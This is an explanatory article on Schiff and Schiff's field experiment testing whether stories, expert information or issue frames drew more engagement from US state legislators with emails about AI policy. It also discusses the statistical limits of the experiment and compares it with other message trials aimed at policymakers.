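# Schiff and Schiff's field experiment on how US state legislators respond to messages about AI policy

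## Why test what makes state legislators pay attention to AI?

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists who now run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to test how US state legislators respond to messages about AI. They emailed each of more than 7,300 legislative offices either a story about AI, expert information about AI, or a plain description of the think tank, then tracked who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), they reported that, compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent. They concluded that stories engage legislators just as well as expert information, even on a technical subject.

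### How an issue reaches the agenda

Legislators have time for only a few of the issues that people bring to them. Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and some ways of defining them, get policymakers' attention. For example, a legislature may treat facial recognition as a cause of wrongful arrests or as a tool police need, and the two views lead to different bills.

The Multiple Streams Framework, which goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, is a widely used account of this process. Daniel Schiff (2023) applied it to AI in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. In this framework, problems, solutions and politics develop partly independently. People notice problems through scandals, disasters and statistics, while specialists work out possible solutions, often out of public view. The public mood and the party in office determine how well these are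 received. An issue gets onto the agenda when a policy entrepreneur connects these problems, solutions and politics. A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that works to get an issue or a solution adopted.

Idaho had such entrepreneurs in 2019, when it became the first state to pass a law regulating algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff traced the bill through its hearings in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). Jeff Clayton, who directed a trade association of bail insurance companies, helped draft the bill and testified for it. The companies had a stake because reformers wanted risk assessment to replace cash bail.

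The bill's supporters first argued that the algorithms let racial bias into the courts. One legislator denied this, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers called the worry speculative compared with the known unfairness of cash bail. So Clayton and the bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney, argued instead that nobody could see inside the "black box". The legislature dropped the requirement that the tools be free from bias, kept the requirement of public access to their documentation, and passed the bill unanimously.

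In Idaho, the framing changed. An issue frame is the side of a subject that a message stresses. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) distinguished three frames in US debate about AI: innovation (growth, productivity, a skilled workforce), ethics (bias, privacy, human rights) and competition (the danger of losing a technological contest with China). The email experiment compared messages that stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI with messages that stressed its social and ethical side.

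A narrative, unlike a frame, is a message that tells a story with characters and events. One story in the emails was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. That story uses the ethics frame, but a fact sheet on how often face matching fails could use it too. Because either frame can be presented in a story or a fact sheet, an experiment can vary the frame and the form separately. The Narrative Policy Framework is a body of theory about stories in politics. *Making sense of complexity* (Peterson, Booth and Jones, 2025) sets out ten propositions on what the framework could add to research on agenda-setting.

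### The case for expertise and the case for stories

AI is hard to understand, and people draw opposite conclusions from this about what will move a legislator.

Many people expect lawmakers who face an unfamiliar technical subject to turn to experts. In a summary of their experiment for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff note that governments have acted on this belief by launching task forces, funding fellowships and rotating staff between government, industry and universities. The belief also has a practical basis, since a legislator voting on risk assessment algorithms needs to know roughly what they do, and an anecdote may not explain that. Legislators also seem to value expertise among their colleagues. A Rutgers project (2024) starts from earlier findings that state legislators with a scientific or technical education often serve as trusted sources for other members.

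Colorado offers suggestive evidence that academics can influence legislators on AI. In 2021 its legislature split along party lines over a bill on AI in insurance pricing, and no academic testified. In 2022 a bill to limit facial recognition won Republican votes. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of it, more than any other kind of witness. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may help to explain the difference. But the bills differed in many other ways, including the opposition they faced. Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill or asked for radical changes to it, whereas the organisations that represented users of facial recognition disagreed among themselves.

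The rival expectation is that stories influence legislators as they influence other people. A busy reader can immediately understand a story about a wrongful arrest without knowing how face matching works. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), a law article, argues that policymakers rely on familiar narratives when faced with the kind of uncertainty AI creates, because it is new, fast-moving and poorly understood even by experts.

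There is experimental evidence about the public, though on another subject. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, ran an online experiment with about 6,000 people on the Inflation Reduction Act, a US climate law. Learning about the law strengthened people's belief that government responds to citizens by 0.07 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). Watching a short fictional story about climate campaigners, loosely presented as the background to the law, strengthened that belief by 0.5 standard deviations. The information alone had no effect on climate advocacy, while the story raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19 percent and information-seeking about climate marches by 54 percent.

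These differences are large, but they are limited evidence about legislators. The story was about campaigning, so it differed from the information in content as well as form, which may be why it did more to strengthen people's faith in campaigning. Legislators also routinely hear moving stories from advocates. They may have learned to discount such stories, or they may be as open to a good one as anyone else.

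Both expectations start from the fact that most legislators lack the expertise to deal with AI. They differ on how people act when they lack expertise, and general reasoning about complexity is not enough to determine which is right.

### State AI policy around 2021

When the emails went out, state legislatures had begun to discuss AI but had done little to regulate it. Legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022, according to Jacobson and colleagues. The researchers identified 19 enacted measures specifically about AI, excluding laws on self-driving cars and general data privacy. Six of the 19 imposed some form of regulation. Most set up a commission, built some capacity within government or encouraged the industry, as Alabama did in a resolution commending it.

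| Law | What it does | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opens documents on pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must notify applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews interview videos | Both parties in support |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person must report data on race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans against |
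| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their use of AI for discrimination and report on it | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pauses purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and sets interim rules | Republicans divided |
| Alabama, 2022 | Facial recognition may not be the only basis for an arrest | Not examined by Jacobson and colleagues |

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) counts bills from a year earlier and reaches a somewhat higher total of 181, of which 27 became law. Both totals are small compared with the 1,208 bills that MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* records for 2025 alone.

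The parties had not settled into positions either, as the right-hand column of the table suggests. Parinandi and colleagues examined 32 roll-call votes on AI between 2019 and 2022 and measured how united each party was. At first the parties were less united on AI than on other subjects, but their unity rose quickly and by the last year was above the average for all votes. Democrats were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI, while votes on bills to promote the industry showed no clear party pattern. The sample is small, and the researchers make no causal claim about the rise in unity.

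On an old issue, a legislator usually knows the party's position before opening an email, so a message can make little difference. In late 2021, many legislators had no party position on AI to follow. That made it a good time to test the effects of messages, but the results may not apply once party positions are firmer.

Schiff and Schiff say they chose state legislators because they are important, understudied, and numerous enough for an experiment. They had become more important because the federal government was doing so little about AI. Congress had passed no comprehensive law on it, and CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a research summary from New York University, describes state legislatures as increasingly vital to policymaking during federal gridlock. Many state legislatures also have few resources. Some meet for only a month a year, and their members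 have little help in working out what an algorithm does.

One reason to test state legislators is that there are more than 7,000 of them, compared with 535 voting members of Congress. The experiment used six versions of its email, so in Congress each version would have gone to about 90 offices, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in click rates.

### Which side of AI do policymakers respond to?

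Daniel Schiff had already looked for an answer in 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020, which the government itself had collected as its key papers on AI. They included strategies, technical reports and requests for information. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled over 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames in them.

Schiff found the ethics frame in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the innovation frame (59) and far more than the geopolitical one (37). But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Ethical language was concentrated in introductions and mission statements and was less common in discussions of concrete measures. Even where it appeared, it often served another purpose. For instance, the Department of Commerce treated unfairness as a commercial problem, worrying that suspicions of bias "may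 slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology".

Schiff also counted the events that officials cited as reasons to act. Nearly 96 percent were developments such as technical advances and moves by rival powers. The rest were protests, scandals and disasters, which only ten documents mentioned. Wrongful arrests through facial recognition were in the news in those years, but the official documents barely mention them. The story of Robert Williams was therefore nearly the opposite of what federal officials were writing about.

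This pattern may mean that policymakers care less about the ethics of AI than their mission statements suggest, in which case an advocate would do better to talk about jobs and China. Or it may be specific to executive agencies, which wrote most of the documents and tend to treat a new subject in terms of their existing duties. Schiff allows that scandals may have swayed legislators without showing up in agency reports. A single researcher also did all the labelling, and another might have applied some labels differently.

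Evidence on members of Congress suggested that the economic frame would get more attention than the ethical one. Schiff compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages about AI from the public with 1,477 from Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Congress tended to follow when the public talked more about AI in general or about its economic side, but not when the public talked about ethics. Schiff warns that such methods can give only limited evidence of cause. The same news may prompt both groups to talk, and a member of Congress who tweets about growth may have been planning to do so anyway.

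### What an experiment adds

Schiff's doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), combined this observational work with the experiment on state legislators. It was a field experiment, meaning that the researchers ran it where the behaviour normally takes place. Legislators' offices received outreach from a real organisation, with an invitation to a real webinar. In a survey, few politicians would admit that they prefer stories to facts, and many may not know what catches their attention.

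The experiment randomly assigned which email each office received. A think tank that chose the recipients itself might send the story about a wrongful arrest to legislators known for their interest in civil rights, who would have clicked on almost anything about facial recognition. Their clicks would then be weak evidence of the story's effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, workload, curiosity about AI and everything else, including traits that nobody has measured. If one group then clicks more often than another, by a margin too large to be explained by chance, the difference in the emails caused it.

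Chance could still produce a false finding, because a study like this one allows many comparisons, such as stories against facts, ethics against economics, clicks against registrations, and Republicans against Democrats. If researchers make twenty independent comparisons where no real difference exists, and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, the probability of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Schiff and Schiff guarded against this by pre-registering their study, which means filing the hypotheses and plan of analysis before seeing the results. Readers can then tell planned tests from patterns noticed afterwards.

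The researchers randomly assigned only the content of the emails. They could not randomly assign offices to well-staffed legislatures or to states that had already passed a law on AI. If offices in such places engage more or less than others, the cause may be the staff, the law, or some other difference between the states.

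## How was the experiment run, and what did it find?

Schiff and Schiff simultaneously varied their emails' influence strategy (what the email offered) and issue frame. The account below is based on the article's abstract and their summary for the LSE blog.

### Six emails and a webinar

Each of the three strategies (a narrative, expert information, or only background on the think tank) had two versions, one economic and geopolitical, the other social and ethical, for a total of six emails. Schiff and Schiff divided these at random among the roughly 7,300 offices. The webinar in the invitation took place in December 2021.

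The narratives described in the summary include the story of Robert Williams and one about growing competition between the US and China. The expert information was more neutral and factual, and came with a fact sheet. The control email described the think tank and linked to its website. All the emails came from the same organisation, so comparing responses to the control email with responses to the others shows what a story or facts add to an ordinary introduction.

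Combining the two features lets the researchers use each office in two comparisons. They can compare stories with facts by pooling the two frames, and compare the frames by pooling the three strategies. If the six groups were equal, about 2,433 offices received each strategy and about 3,650 received each frame.

However, the two narratives differ in more than their frame. One is about something that happened to a named person, Robert Williams, while the other is about two countries. If legislators prefer economic subjects but also prefer stories about individuals, the two preferences could cancel out and make the frames look equally engaging. Comparing the frames among the expert information emails alone would avoid this problem.

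Schiff and Schiff counted clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance as engagement, although clicking takes much less time than attending a webinar. The abstract gives a single figure for all engagement, so the increases may come mostly from clicks.

The abstract does not list opening the email as an outcome, and it would have been a poor measure in late 2021. In September of that year, Apple's system began recording emails as opened even when nobody had opened them, according to *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication to All of Us* (2024), a study of emails to volunteers in a US health research programme.

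### Stories, facts and frames

For every 100 offices that engaged after the control email, 128 engaged after expert information and 134 after a narrative, in groups of the same size. These are increases of 28 and 34 percent, and *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* treats the gap between them as no real difference. The LSE summary gives 30 percent for narratives, which may be rounded.

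Legislators engaged as much with messages about the ethical side of AI as with messages about the economic side. According to the summary, this held regardless of party. Schiff and Schiff found this surprising because so much official discussion treats AI as a tool of innovation.

A survey from the same weeks is consistent with these findings. In December 2021 the researchers followed up the experiment by inviting 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI, and Jacobson and colleagues later reported the results. Given two statements, 73 percent of respondents, including 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans, chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the statement that its benefits are tremendous and the risks will not be too hard to address. But only 129 offices took part, about 2 percent of those invited, and people who answer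 a survey about AI may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

Engagement was higher in states with more professional legislatures, meaning those with more capacity. The Squire Index, a common measure of legislative professionalism, combines staff, session length and members' pay. Engagement was also higher in states with less experience of AI policy, described in the summary as states that had not yet legislated on AI. Jacobson and colleagues counted twelve states that passed at least one measure specifically about AI from 2019 to 2021, though Schiff and Schiff may have measured experience differently.

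The experiment did not assign these traits at random, so it is unclear why they are associated with engagement. Legislators in professional legislatures may engage more because they have more staff to read email, and those in states with an AI law may engage less because they feel they have dealt with the subject. Some states also have both traits. California and New York have highly professional legislatures and had already acted on AI, so the first trait predicts high engagement there and the second predicts low engagement.

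According to the summary, high-capacity legislatures "engaged much more overall", which supports the claim that offices in these states click more, whatever they receive. This is different from the claim that a story or fact sheet increases their engagement more than it does elsewhere, compared with the control email. An advocate deciding where a good story is most worth writing needs evidence of that larger increase.

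### Why the base rate matters

The increases of 28 and 34 percent are relative to the share of offices that engaged after the control email. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives that share, which is needed to convert the increases to percentage points.

Suppose that 2,433 offices receive the control email, 2,433 receive expert information and 2,433 receive a narrative, and that the increases are exactly those in the abstract. The table shows the results for base rates of 3 and 10 percent. The lower rate is realistic for emails to legislators, because about 3 percent clicked on a link in a 2021 trial that Purtle, Nelson and colleagues reported in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (2022).

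| Invented example | Base rate 3% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Offices engaged after the control email | 73 | 243 |
| Offices engaged after expert information | 93 | 311 |
| Offices engaged after a narrative | 98 | 326 |
| Expert information minus control, in percentage points | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.9) | 2.8 (1.0 to 4.6) |
| Narrative minus control | 1.0 (−0.01 to 2.1) | 3.4 (1.6 to 5.2) |
| Narrative minus expert information | 0.2 (−0.9 to 1.3) | 0.6 (−1.3 to 2.5) |

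The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. They show roughly which true differences are compatible with the numbers, given that chance decides which offices end up in which group. To calculate one, take the share engaged in each group, p₁ and p₂, and the number of offices per group, n. The standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference. For expert information against the control email at a base rate of 3 percent, the standard error is √[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.0384 × 0.9616)/2,433], or 0.52 percentage points. The interval is therefore 0.84 points plus or minus 1.02.

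At a base rate of 3 percent, expert information adds 20 offices out of 2,433. The confidence interval includes zero, so chance could plausibly explain the increase. The narrative adds 25 offices, which falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. At a base rate of 10 percent, the same relative increases would amount to 68 and 83 extra offices, and chance would be a poor explanation for either.

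Readers cannot calculate the real base rate from the example, because the real groups may not have been equal and the researchers may have adjusted for differences between offices, which can make estimates more precise.

The practical size of the effect also depends on the base rate. For every 1,000 emails, sending a narrative instead of the control email would gain about 10 offices in the first case and 34 in the second. Both are increases of 34 percent, but the difference matters to an organisation deciding whether to put a week of work into a story.

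This problem is common in medical research. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026) warns that relative figures can make a benefit look larger than it is when the outcome is rare. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, therefore recommends giving the absolute difference as well. In the reviews that the protocol cites, only 8 to 20 percent of trials followed this advice.

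### Does finding no difference mean that stories and facts work equally well?

The bottom row of the table bears on the study's main conclusion. In both cases the interval for narratives against expert information includes zero, so the example provides no good evidence that either works better, but it also does not show that they work equally well. At a base rate of 3 percent, the true difference could be nearly one percentage point in favour of expert information or more than one point in favour of narratives. Those are large differences when only about 4 percent of offices engage.

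*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) describes the general mistake of looking for a difference, failing to find one, and reporting that there is none. A study can fail to find a difference because the difference is tiny or because the study was too small to detect it. No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers decide how small a difference must be not to matter, then check whether the entire range of plausible differences falls within that limit.

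Suppose an advocate would not act differently if engagement after a story were less than 20 percent higher or lower than after expert information. In the invented example with a base rate of 10 percent, the 90 percent interval (the usual one for this test) runs from 7 percent lower engagement after a story to 18 percent higher. Both ends are within the limit, so stories and expert information would count as equivalent. With a base rate of 3 percent, the interval runs from 17 percent lower to 32 percent higher, so the test fails. With a stricter limit of 10 percent, it would fail at both base rates.

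Such inconclusive results also occur in real email experiments. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (2025) tested whether a header that made a disaster warning feel closer to home would lead more people to open the email. With the header, 54.9 percent opened it, compared with 53.2 percent in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it also failed an equivalence test, so the researchers called the effect inconclusive.

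A larger experiment could in principle detect a small difference between narratives and expert information, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out that the number of participants needed rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. If the true effects were a 34 percent increase in engagement for narratives and 28 percent for expert information, an experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap would need about 50,000 offices per group at a base rate of 10 percent, and about 183,000 at 3 percent. The US has only 7,383 state legislators, so a single mailing to them could rule out a very large advantage for narratives but could not settle whether there is a small advantage.

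The finding on frames is somewhat firmer because each frame went to half the offices rather than a third. But if the two frames had drawn the same share of clicks in the invented example, the interval would include differences of up to about 24 percent in either direction at the lower base rate and 12 percent at the higher one.

The claim that this held regardless of party is harder to establish because it requires comparing the frame's effect among Democrats with its effect among Republicans. If the parties were equal in size, that comparison would be twice as uncertain as the overall comparison of frames, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the parties.

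### What a click measures

Random assignment protects the comparison between emails from the many measurement errors that affect every email alike, but not from errors that affect some emails more than others.

Some clicks may come from staff instead of legislators. Purtle and colleagues describe their data as coming from legislative offices because they could not know who had engaged. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, another trial with state legislators, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) emailed staff as well as members because some members have little capacity to check their own email. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair by spreading well-staffed offices evenly over the six emails, but the clicks may still measure an aide's attention instead of the legislator's. An aide who clicks on a fact sheet may brief the legislator, or may read it and do nothing.

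Offices can also pass emails on to each other. Purtle and colleagues were worried enough about this to send every legislator in a state the same version of their message, but Schiff and Schiff assigned emails to individual offices. If legislators who received the control email also saw a colleague's email about Robert Williams, the two groups would become more alike, and the experiment would tend to underestimate the story's effect. Assigning whole states, however, leaves only fifty units to randomise, which makes the estimates much less precise.

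Software is another source of clicks. Ostapyk, Askin and colleagues (2026), in *When patrons “click” with the library’s literature searches*, tracked links that a Canadian health library sent to hospital staff and found clicks from countries where the library was unlikely to have users. They concluded that web crawlers and email programs that scan incoming links were probably responsible, and removed the suspicious addresses from their data. Microsoft's Safe Links security service, for example, scans links before it delivers a message and tests those without an established reputation in the background, according to Microsoft's documentation.

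If software clicks equally often on every email, it does not create a false difference between groups, but it shrinks the relative difference. With the invented base rate of 3 percent and about 4 percent for a narrative, false clicks from another 3 percent of offices in each group would raise the shares to about 6 and 7 percent and cut the relative increase from 34 percent to 17 percent. Some mail systems prevent researchers from recording real clicks. This lowers every count in proportion, so the relative increase stays the same but is less certain.

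However, software may not treat every email the same way. Safe Links has a setting that applies extra scanning to links that point to files. If a fact sheet was a downloadable file and the control email linked to an ordinary website, software like this might have tested the fact sheet link more often. Random assignment would not prevent this, because the difference comes from the emails themselves.

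The control email linked to a think tank's home page, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet about AI. Some offices may have clicked on the fact sheet only because a short document on a specific subject is more useful than a home page. In that case, the increases of 28 and 34 percent partly measure the appeal of the link. An experiment could separate this from the effect of the message by attaching the same fact sheet to every email, including the control.

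This weakens the comparison with the control email more than the comparison between stories and facts, because the story and fact emails both linked to material about AI. Webinar registrations would also give a cleaner test, because every email invited offices to the same event. Attendance would be better still, because security software would not affect it.

A reader can also take in a message without clicking. The researchers who emailed health summaries to volunteers called the click rate a coarse measure because their summaries were short and many people probably read them without clicking further. If the email about Robert Williams told most of the story in its text, some readers may have felt no need for the link, while a brief mention of a fact sheet may have led others to click for the facts. Clicks would then understate the attention the story received, and random assignment cannot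 correct for this either.

Finally, the experiment measured engagement, and a click does not show that anyone changed their mind. The abstract refers only to engagement, but the LSE summary describes narratives as "persuasive". A legislator might open a story about a wrongful arrest out of sympathy or curiosity, or to prepare an argument against a bill on facial recognition. To test persuasion, researchers would have to compare legislators' opinions after they received different emails. The follow-up survey included the right kind of question, but its 129 responses come to only about 21 for each of the six emails, too few to detect anything but a very large change of opinion.

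## Do other trials agree, and does attention lead to action?

Schiff and Schiff found that stories engaged legislators about as well as facts did. When researchers in health and social policy tested similar messages on American policymakers, stories sometimes raised engagement and sometimes lowered it. One story made legislators less willing to promote a policy.

### Does it matter whose story it is?

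In five randomised trials, a team at Penn State University emailed policymakers fact sheets on substance use and added a story to some of the emails (Long and colleagues, 2024, *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement*). The team counted how many recipients opened the email, clicked on the fact sheet or replied. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails, according to the university's own account of the research (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*).

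Recipients clicked on the fact sheet more often when the sender described their own experience of substance use (p = .049) or their reasons for studying it (p = .012). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the story had no effect. In two other trials, recipients opened, replied and clicked less often when the email told someone else's story than when it had no story (p < .001 for every comparison).

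The evidence that someone else's story can do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the sender's own story helps. A p-value of .049 is barely under the usual .05 threshold, and with at least fifteen comparisons, it could easily be a false positive.

In the last trial, emails with a story of lived experience drew more replies than emails without one, whether the sender was the story's author (p = .002) or a researcher who had written the fact sheet (p = .028). Passing on another person's story raised replies here, though it had lowered them before. Recipients still opened the email more often when the story's author sent it.

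Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suggests that policymakers may find it inauthentic when a sender tells someone else's story. That is plausible, but the trials recorded only policymakers' behaviour, not their impressions. People also decide whether to open an email before they read it, so the drop in opens probably came from something visible in the inbox, such as the sender's name or the subject line.

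The AI think tank's two stories together raised engagement by about a third, even though neither was about the sender. One was about Robert Williams's arrest, and the other was about the US and China. If the inauthenticity explanation applied everywhere, these stories should have done badly.

Differences between the control emails explain part of the conflict. In the Penn State trials, the control email already contained the fact sheet, so the researchers measured what a story adds to facts. Schiff and Schiff's control email described a think tank and offered neither a story nor a fact sheet. A story can attract more interest than that description and still add nothing to a good fact sheet. Schiff and Schiff also compared stories with expert information, which is closer to the Penn State design, and found no real difference.

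The recipients also differed. The Penn State team wrote to people it had identified as "legislative champions" on substance use from their public statements, social media posts or legislative work. These people had probably heard many accounts of addiction and may have opened emails mainly for new evidence. Schiff and Schiff wrote to nearly every state legislative office in 2021, when most had probably heard few stories about AI.

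The topic and the type of sender may matter too. Addiction is private and carries a stigma, so a researcher who recounts another person's addiction may appear to be using them. Williams's arrest was already public, so an organisation that mentions it is closer to passing on news. Neither team varied the topic or the kind of recipient, so the trials cannot separate these explanations. Sending the same account of the arrest from Williams himself and from a think tank would at least test whether it matters that the sender is telling their own story.

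Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) compared stories and facts more directly in *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, a trial that showed 331 local officials a policy brief on how zoning rules can help prevent obesity. The officials saw either a conventional summary, stories about people in two kinds of neighbourhood, risk figures in a simple visual form, or a mix of stories and risk figures. No version scored significantly higher than the others, and overall 42 percent of the officials said they were likely to use the brief.

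This result agrees with Schiff and Schiff's but adds little evidence for it, because only about 83 officials saw each version. Even if two versions had both scored exactly 42 percent, the true difference between them could plausibly be as large as 15 percentage points in either direction.

If legislators preferred stories and their aides preferred facts, an experiment that combined their clicks could find no difference between the two styles. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* (2020), a systematic review, describes an earlier test of four styles of brief with state-level policymakers. Their opinions on a brief's usefulness varied with its style and with the kind of policymaker reading it.

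### Can a story reduce support?

In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested persuasion by asking legislators for their opinions. In autumn 2019 they invited 7,387 state and territorial legislators to an online survey about childcare, and they analysed 623 responses.

The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to read a story, a plain argument, a shortened version of the story with the argument, or nothing. All the messages called for state help with childcare fees and for incentives to open good facilities, train staff and pay them a living wage. The story was about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple struggling to find affordable care for their two children so that Alisha could return to work.

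Winett and colleagues predicted that the story would raise support. The table compares legislators who read it with those who read nothing, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Effect of the story | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the policies | −0.27 | .210 |
| Intention to promote them, for instance by introducing them for debate | −0.36 | .044 |
| Agreement with arguments for the policies | −0.30 | .063 |
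| Agreement with arguments against them | +0.42 | .022 |

All four differences are unfavourable to the policies, though only two are statistically significant. The plain argument left support almost unchanged. The story also reduced agreement with the favourable arguments by 0.57 points more among Republicans than among Democrats.

The same story raised support among the general public, regardless of party, in another study that autumn. So results like the climate story's, which strengthened people's faith in campaigning, may not carry over to legislators. Winett and colleagues point out that most legislatures had recently debated childcare, so many respondents had a record on the subject. Legislators also have to weigh a proposal against the rest of the budget, and they use stories themselves to win arguments. Winett and colleagues also suspect that the story's emphasis on fairness for families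 with fewer resources put off conservatives.

The evidence for a backfire is moderate. Support for the policies, the most direct measure, did not change significantly, and the analysis includes only about 8 percent of those invited. The comparison with the control group is also flawed. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, a rule they had set in advance. This removed hurried legislators from the message groups but not from the control group, which received no message. The groups remained similar in party, age and education, but they may have differed in patience or interest.

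These results do not contradict Schiff and Schiff's, because a story can hold a reader's attention without persuading them. AI was also a newer subject than childcare, and fewer legislators had a position to defend. The parties were almost three points apart on childcare before the story could make any difference, a gap roughly ten times the story's estimated effect on support.

### Which facts get attention?

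Some kinds of expert information also appeal to legislators more than others. Purtle and colleagues tested whether legislators pay more attention to research when it covers costs and their own state. In March and April 2021, they sent two emails about child abuse and other harmful childhood experiences. The first reached 6,509 legislators. One version gave figures for the legislator's state and the cost to its public services. Another gave the state figures without the costs, and the control version gave only national figures.

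Among legislators whose emails mentioned costs, 22.8 percent viewed the first email, compared with 14.9 percent of those sent state figures without costs and 18.5 percent of those sent national figures. Purtle and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the words "economic impact" in the subject line, which recipients see first.

Only Democrats responded to the information on costs. Among Democrats, 28.4 percent viewed the version with costs and 19.3 percent viewed the one with national figures. Among Republicans, the shares were 17.4 and 17.8 percent. This surprised the researchers, because in earlier surveys Republican legislators had placed more value on economic evidence than Democrats had. The difference between the surveys and the experiment shows why it is useful to test behaviour. The result also fits Schiff and Schiff's finding that the economic side of AI had no special appeal for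 either party.

However, the evidence on views is weaker than the 6,509 recipients suggest, because Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version. Once they allowed for similarities within states, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their estimate for costs against national figures was 21 percent higher odds of viewing the email, with a confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 166 percent higher. (The odds are the probability of viewing divided by the probability of not viewing.)

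The additional views did not lead to additional clicks. About 3 percent of legislators clicked through to the policy brief, whichever version they received. Of the 6,509 legislators, 16, or less than 0.3 percent, asked to consult the researcher.

Differences in the links may explain why Schiff and Schiff found an effect on engagement while Purtle and colleagues found none on clicks. All of Purtle's emails linked to a one-page brief on the same subject, so no version had the advantage that a fact sheet may have over a think tank's home page. Still, Purtle's trial does not rule out increases as large as those in the AI experiment. Even before the researchers allowed for similarities within states, the interval for clicks ran from 33 percent lower odds to 40 percent higher.

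Once officials are reading, the size of a reported benefit seems to matter more than the quality of the research behind it. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 local government employees pairs of invented programmes with randomly varied details and asked which, if either, they would recommend. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large reported effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme if the evidence came from a randomised experiment instead of a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance.

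Only 2.5 percent of these respondents held elected office, and the choices were hypothetical. But the result suggests that two equally accurate fact sheets could have very different effects, depending on which findings come first.

### Does attention change what legislators do?

In a pilot for *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, researchers emailed 20 policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories an invitation to sign a public pledge. Some of the emails included personal stories. Thirty-five percent of the policymakers clicked on the link, but none signed. The pilot was tiny, but the result led the researchers to reconsider using signatures as their main outcome.

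In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) measured legislators' public support for real bills and budget items. They worked with three lobbyists, who gave technical information to randomly chosen legislators.

| Experiment | Who lobbied, and how | Measure of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
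| Northern state, 2016 | A college's lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Northern state, 2018 | President of a trade association, by email | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

In the 2016 and 2017 email experiments, the lobbyist asked legislators to tweet in support of two budget items and sent each legislator a research report on one of the items. The experiments therefore tested whether adding information makes a request more effective. The information had no detectable effect, and sending a report on the same item in both years did not help either.

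The information did not raise support in any of the four experiments, but the email experiments could have missed a small effect. An increase of a third, like the one Schiff and Schiff found for engagement, would have been about one percentage point in 2016 and 2017, less than the standard errors of 1.4 and 1.7 points.

The southern experiment also tested whether the messenger mattered. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members. He briefed legislators on bills to help veterans, while a member of the legislature's staff gave other legislators the same information. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer briefed them on, over 10 percentage points more than in the control group.

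Much of that gap arose by chance, because the random assignment gave the staffer more than a fair share of two popular bills. After the researchers corrected for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the experiment alone cannot show that the briefings worked. Better evidence comes from a similar experiment that Zelizer ran with the same staffer the previous year, which found an increase of about 5 points. Together, the two experiments make it likely that legislators respond to information from a trusted colleague. They give weaker evidence that the same information fails when it comes from a lobbyist.

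Schiff and Schiff sent all their emails from one think tank, so they could not test how much the sender mattered. It may have mattered a good deal, since Scott and colleagues cite earlier research in which lawmakers trusted university research more than research from advocacy groups and think tanks. The same fact sheet might have got more engagement if a university or a legislature's research office had sent it. The story about Williams might have gained less from such a sender, since readers can understand a wrongful arrest without trusting anyone's analysis.

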